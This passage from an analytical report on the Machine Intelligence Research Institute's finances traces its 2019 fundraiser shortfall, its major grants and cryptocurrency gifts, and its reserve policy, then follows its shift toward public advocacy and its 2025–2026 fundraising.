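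Effective altruists as a group do not seem to have been giving less. Those who took part in the Giving Tuesday campaign gave about $1.1M in 2019, up from $719,000 the year before, although the organisers had also worked harder to find donors. Gifts to MIRI on the day grew more slowly, from $61,023 to $77,325. *Footnotes for "How did we do in 2019?"*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that donations grew 30% over the year to January 2020, and 40% among people giving between $10,000 and $100,000. GiveWell's donors are not the same people as MIRI's, but these figures make it less likely that the drive fell short because MIRI's potential supporters were generally short of money.

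Finally, MIRI wondered whether its own advice had contributed to the shortfall. When supporters asked whether to give now or later, it had tended to answer "now", so some of them may have made their 2019 gifts in 2017 or 2018. Its public advice had been more mixed. In December 2017 it told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, while adding that it knew of no better use for their money than MIRI. Early giving could explain part of the fall from 2018, but only a donor-by-donor comparison would show whether it did. MIRI published a breakdown of new and returning donors for 2018 but did not include one in its review of the 2019 drive.

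About $107,000 of the fall from 2018 did not come from lost matching. Secrecy, the larger budget, early giving, career changes and luck could each have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much, if at all. One or two large donors could account for the whole amount, and a single donor might have had several of these reasons.

### What the shortfall cost

MIRI missed its target by $398,880, or about three weeks of spending at the $6.8M a year it planned for 2020. The money it did raise would cover between four and five weeks.

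After the drive, MIRI estimated that it had entered 2020 with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves, compared with the 1.25 to 1.5 years it had wanted. At the planned rate of spending, the bottom of the range was $340,000 lower than it had wanted and the top was $680,000 lower. The drive's shortfall lies between those sums, so it is consistent with the two ranges. Because the ranges overlap, MIRI may have had the reserves it wanted even though the drive missed its target by 40%.

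MIRI said it could go ahead with "the majority of our growth plans" and did not name anything it would have to drop. The $300,000 cut in the expected BERI grant hurt its reserves almost as much as the drive's shortfall did.

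## Why did MIRI hold no fundraiser from 2020 to 2024?

When MIRI (2025) resumed public fundraising, it said that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had made fundraisers unnecessary. The tax filings support this, but money was only part of the reason. MIRI also stopped growing, lost faith in the research it had asked donors to help expand, and took more than two years to settle on a new direction.

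### A grant nearly thirteen times the size of the drive

In April 2020 MIRI announced that Open Philanthropy would give it $7,703,750 over two years, its largest grant up to then. MIRI was also due about $1.06M that year from a grant Open Philanthropy had made in 2019:

*($7.70M + $1.06M) / 2 ≈ $4.38M a year*

MIRI expected the Open Philanthropy grant to cover about 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. At that rate, the grant would make up the 2019 fundraiser's shortfall in under five weeks. The same announcement reported the reduced BERI grant and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donations from effective altruists. MIRI said the new grants put it in an "unexpectedly good position" to grow.

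MIRI wrote in the announcement that $1.46M of the grant came through a partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but this turned out to be wrong. Prosecutors later charged Delo, and Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. Open Philanthropy stated in a correction to its own announcement of the partnership, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019), that it had never received any money from him. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna paid for the whole grant, so MIRI received the same amount.

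The committee that Open Philanthropy had used for the 2019 grant also set the size of this one, by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier years, and did not point to any new result from MIRI's research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it increased the 2019 grant to $2,652,500 in November 2019, a month before the fundraiser.

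### The cancelled drive of 2020

MIRI at first intended to hold a fundraiser in 2020. MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said that "contrary to my previous announcement" there would be no formal fundraiser, though supporters could still give on Giving Tuesday. If the earlier announcement came in the autumn, as seems likely for a winter fundraiser, MIRI already knew about the April grant when it made that announcement, so the grant alone would not explain the change of plan.

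Bourgon gave the reasons in December. MIRI's research was in transition, and it had already received strong support that year. MIRI (2020) listed:

- $4.38M from Open Philanthropy
- $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaking programme that distributes money largely from the investor Jaan Tallinn
- about $1.1M from everyone else.

This comes to $6.38M, about $1M less than the "slightly above $7.4M" that MIRI expected to spend. But ProPublica's summary of MIRI's tax filing lists 2020 revenue of $7.84M, slightly more than its expenses of $7.72M. Gifts that arrived after Bourgon's post may explain some of the difference, and the filing may also count grants in different years than MIRI did.

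Whether MIRI needed a fundraiser depends on which of its own rules one applies. It expected to spend $6M to $7.5M in 2021. Under the 2018 rule, which subtracted the money already raised from the next year's budget, it could have justified a target of up to $1.1M. Under the 2019 rule it had little reason to raise money, because its net assets at the end of 2020 were $9.56M, or 1.3 to 1.6 years of planned spending, about the level it had wanted a year earlier. It could also expect another $4.38M from Open Philanthropy in 2021. The finances would have allowed either decision, so the state of the research probably mattered a good deal.

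### "Largely failed"

Soares wrote in the same post that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was that the work was going too slowly. He thought progress in AI set a deadline for alignment research, so a line of research that was too slow to meet it was worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

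Some of the staff on the project left MIRI because it was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the research or experiment with something different. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful than before about other people's approaches, so they had no obvious replacement. MIRI might host several competing approaches, commit to a new one, or carry some of the old ideas forward in another form. Its leaders were also considering leaving Berkeley, since many researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in the countryside and felt they worked better there.

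A year earlier MIRI had asked for $1M to keep hiring, but it now had no settled programme to hire people for. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were "more solid". This was a good reason not to hold a fundraiser, and MIRI could easily have held one anyway without telling donors that its plans were unsettled.

Most of MIRI's research was still private, but it did have some public work it could have asked donors to support. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis you have considered may be false.

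### Two gifts of cryptocurrency

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* describes two gifts that MIRI received in May 2021. Together they came to nearly $20M, which was more than MIRI had ever raised in a year and 33 times what the 2019 drive had raised.

The larger one came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who gave 3,001 MKR, a token that carries voting rights in a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend up to $2.5M a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 in 2025. The yearly limit of $2.5M was about as much as MIRI had raised in its record 2017 fundraiser.

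The other gift was 1,050 ether from Vitalik Buterin, worth $4,378,159, or about $4,170 a coin. At December 2019 prices, the same coins would have been worth between $138,000 and $159,000.

Both donors had also given in 2017, during the previous boom. Some donors had told MIRI in 2019 that they were waiting for a better price. These two may have been among them, but MIRI called Buterin's gift a surprise, and people whose savings have multiplied tend to give more whether or not they planned to.

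At the price on 1 January 2018, Buterin's gift to the 2017 drive was about 990 coins. He gave nearly the same number in 2021, but that gift was worth almost six times as much because the price had risen. So the donors' explanation in 2019 was plausible, and any who did wait helped MIRI a great deal by doing so. But MIRI could not have planned for this, since nobody knew in December 2019 that the price would rise roughly thirtyfold.

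### Living on savings

In November 2021 MIRI (2021) announced that it would again hold no formal fundraiser. It gave no reason this time, but one is easy to guess from its finances. The table gives the figures from its tax filings, as ProPublica lists them.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.55M | $6.05M | $8.62M |
| 2020 | $7.63M | $7.72M | $9.56M |
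| 2021 | $25.77M | $6.81M | $29.61M |
| 2022 | $1.60M | $5.33M | $23.76M |
| 2023 | $1.20M | $6.88M | $19.66M |
| 2024 | $0.60M | $6.51M | $15.24M |

At the end of 2021, MIRI had enough money for more than four years of spending. It could not yet use about $13.1M of the anonymous gift, but the rest of its money would still have lasted 2.4 years at the 2021 rate of spending.

MIRI received $3.4M in contributions from 2022 to 2024, less in total than Open Philanthropy alone had been giving each year. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have renewed its support at anything near that level. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists $15.9M from Open Philanthropy over MIRI's whole history, of which $14.1M came from the grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020.

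MIRI therefore relied on the 2021 gifts. Without them, the same spending would have used up its net assets around the end of 2023. Spending less also helped. MIRI spent $25.5M from 2021 through 2024, compared with the roughly $30.9M it would have spent at its 2020 rate. The $5.3M difference paid for about ten months at the 2024 rate. The saving was even larger compared with MIRI's 2019 plans, when it expected to keep adding researchers.

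### From research to public warning

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, while supporting some of its older research on a smaller scale and arguing with other researchers about how bad the situation was. In 2023 it changed course. Bourgon, by then chief executive, said MIRI's main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress toward AI systems smarter than people. Public communication would support that aim, and research would probably come third.

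MIRI gave two reasons. Its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had responded to their warnings better than they expected. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of.

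One MIRI researcher dissented in a footnote to the announcement, agreeing that a push for regulation could help in the short term but saying that research was what MIRI did best. The researcher also thought that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI lab leaders might achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Most commenters on an effective altruism forum welcomed the change, though one predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work.

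For donors, this was close to being asked to support a different charity. MIRI (2019) wanted to recruit "as many brilliant minds as possible" to work on technical obstacles to alignment, and just over half of its 2020 budget was for existing research staff. For 2026, it projects spending about $8M, with $3.2M for outreach and $2.3M for research. Most of what MIRI now counts as research is about governance, such as how to monitor the chips that AI developers use or how to word a treaty. It still funds a small amount of technical alignment work.

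Anyone who wanted to fund MIRI's older mathematical research had to do so outside MIRI. A commenter on MIRI's June newsletter (MIRI, 2024) reported that a new network had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received only relatively small amounts.

### The cancelled drive of 2024

MIRI planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but dropped it after finding it had more money than expected. It had spent less than planned, and most of its reserves were in stocks and bonds, which had done well. It projected $16M in reserves at the end of the year, enough for just over two years.

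By then MIRI aimed for at least two years of reserves. In 2019 it had called 1.25 to 1.5 years exactly right, and it did not explain the change. Larger reserves make sense for a charity that doesn't know who will fund it next, and MIRI said it did not know how many supporters of its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy. Under the 2019 rule, reserves of $8M to $10.5M would have been enough, since MIRI expected to spend $6.5M to $7M in 2025.

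MIRI projected that it would spend $5.6M in 2024, but its tax filing lists $6.51M. The decision to skip the fundraiser still seems fairly reasonable, because MIRI's net assets of $15.24M at the end of 2024 would have covered the $7.1M it expected to spend in 2025 and the $8M it planned for 2026, with almost nothing left over.

MIRI still invited donations, partly to gauge interest in its new work. A reader complained that the post gave barely any details about MIRI's work that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other AI risk groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details, because much of the year had gone into hiring and projects it had not yet announced, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper appeal the following year.

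### The return in December 2025

The appeal came after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Supporters could read the book and MIRI's draft treaty, but the organization's plans for 2026 were still hard to judge. When one donor asked how to assess future projects, MIRI said it meant to try things unlike anything it had done before, so its record offered little guidance apart from the book.

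MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10M. It wanted two years of reserves at $8M a year:

*(2 × $8M) − $10M = $6M*

This is the same method as in 2019, but with a larger reserve. If MIRI had still wanted only 1.25 to 1.5 years of reserves, it would have needed to raise at most $2M. A further target of $10M would have kept two years of spending in reserve if spending rose to $10M a year.

SFF offered up to $1.6M in counterfactual matching, and donors gave enough to claim all of it. MIRI's first count in January came to only slightly over $1.6M, but late cheques, employer matching and other gifts later raised the total to $1,802,437. More than 70% of this arrived on or after 25 December. Donors gave $582,427 on the last day, nearly as much as the whole 2019 drive had raised.

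The total was $3,402,437, or 57% of the target, compared with 60% in 2019. MIRI also gives $3,409,437 in the same post, but this seems to be a slip, since the gifts and the match add up to the lower number. About 350 people gave. The 155 returning donors supplied 62% of the money and the 195 new donors supplied the rest, so the new strategy had kept some old supporters and attracted many new ones.

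MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, but that depends on whether matching money is counted. The 2017 total included a $300,000 match from professional poker players (MIRI 2017).

| | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts, including employers' matching | $2,204,625 | $1,802,437 |
| Outside matching | $300,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total | $2,504,625 | $3,402,437 |
| Donors | 358 | about 350 |

The 2025 drive was 36% larger than the 2017 drive with matching included, but 18% smaller without it, so MIRI is wrong if "largest" refers to what donors themselves gave. But excluding Buterin and Christian Calderon, the 2017 donors and their employers gave about $1.07M, well below the 2025 figure. The same adjustment can't be made for 2025 because MIRI has not listed its largest gifts from that year.

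In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9M to complete the $6M goal. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10M, more than Open Philanthropy's entire 2020 grant. MIRI had wondered whether the people who funded its alignment research would also fund its new work, and Moskovitz, the largest of those funders, had now done so.

MIRI reported that the drive and the two later gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding them to the $10M in reserves it had expected gives $26.3M, or about 2.6 times as much. That would cover more than three years of spending at $8M a year.

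As of 3 December 2026, MIRI's updates page had no announcement of a fundraiser for that month. If MIRI spent about $8M in 2026, it would have about $18M left, enough for more than two years at the same rate. Under the rule it used in 2024 and 2025, it would not need a fundraiser.
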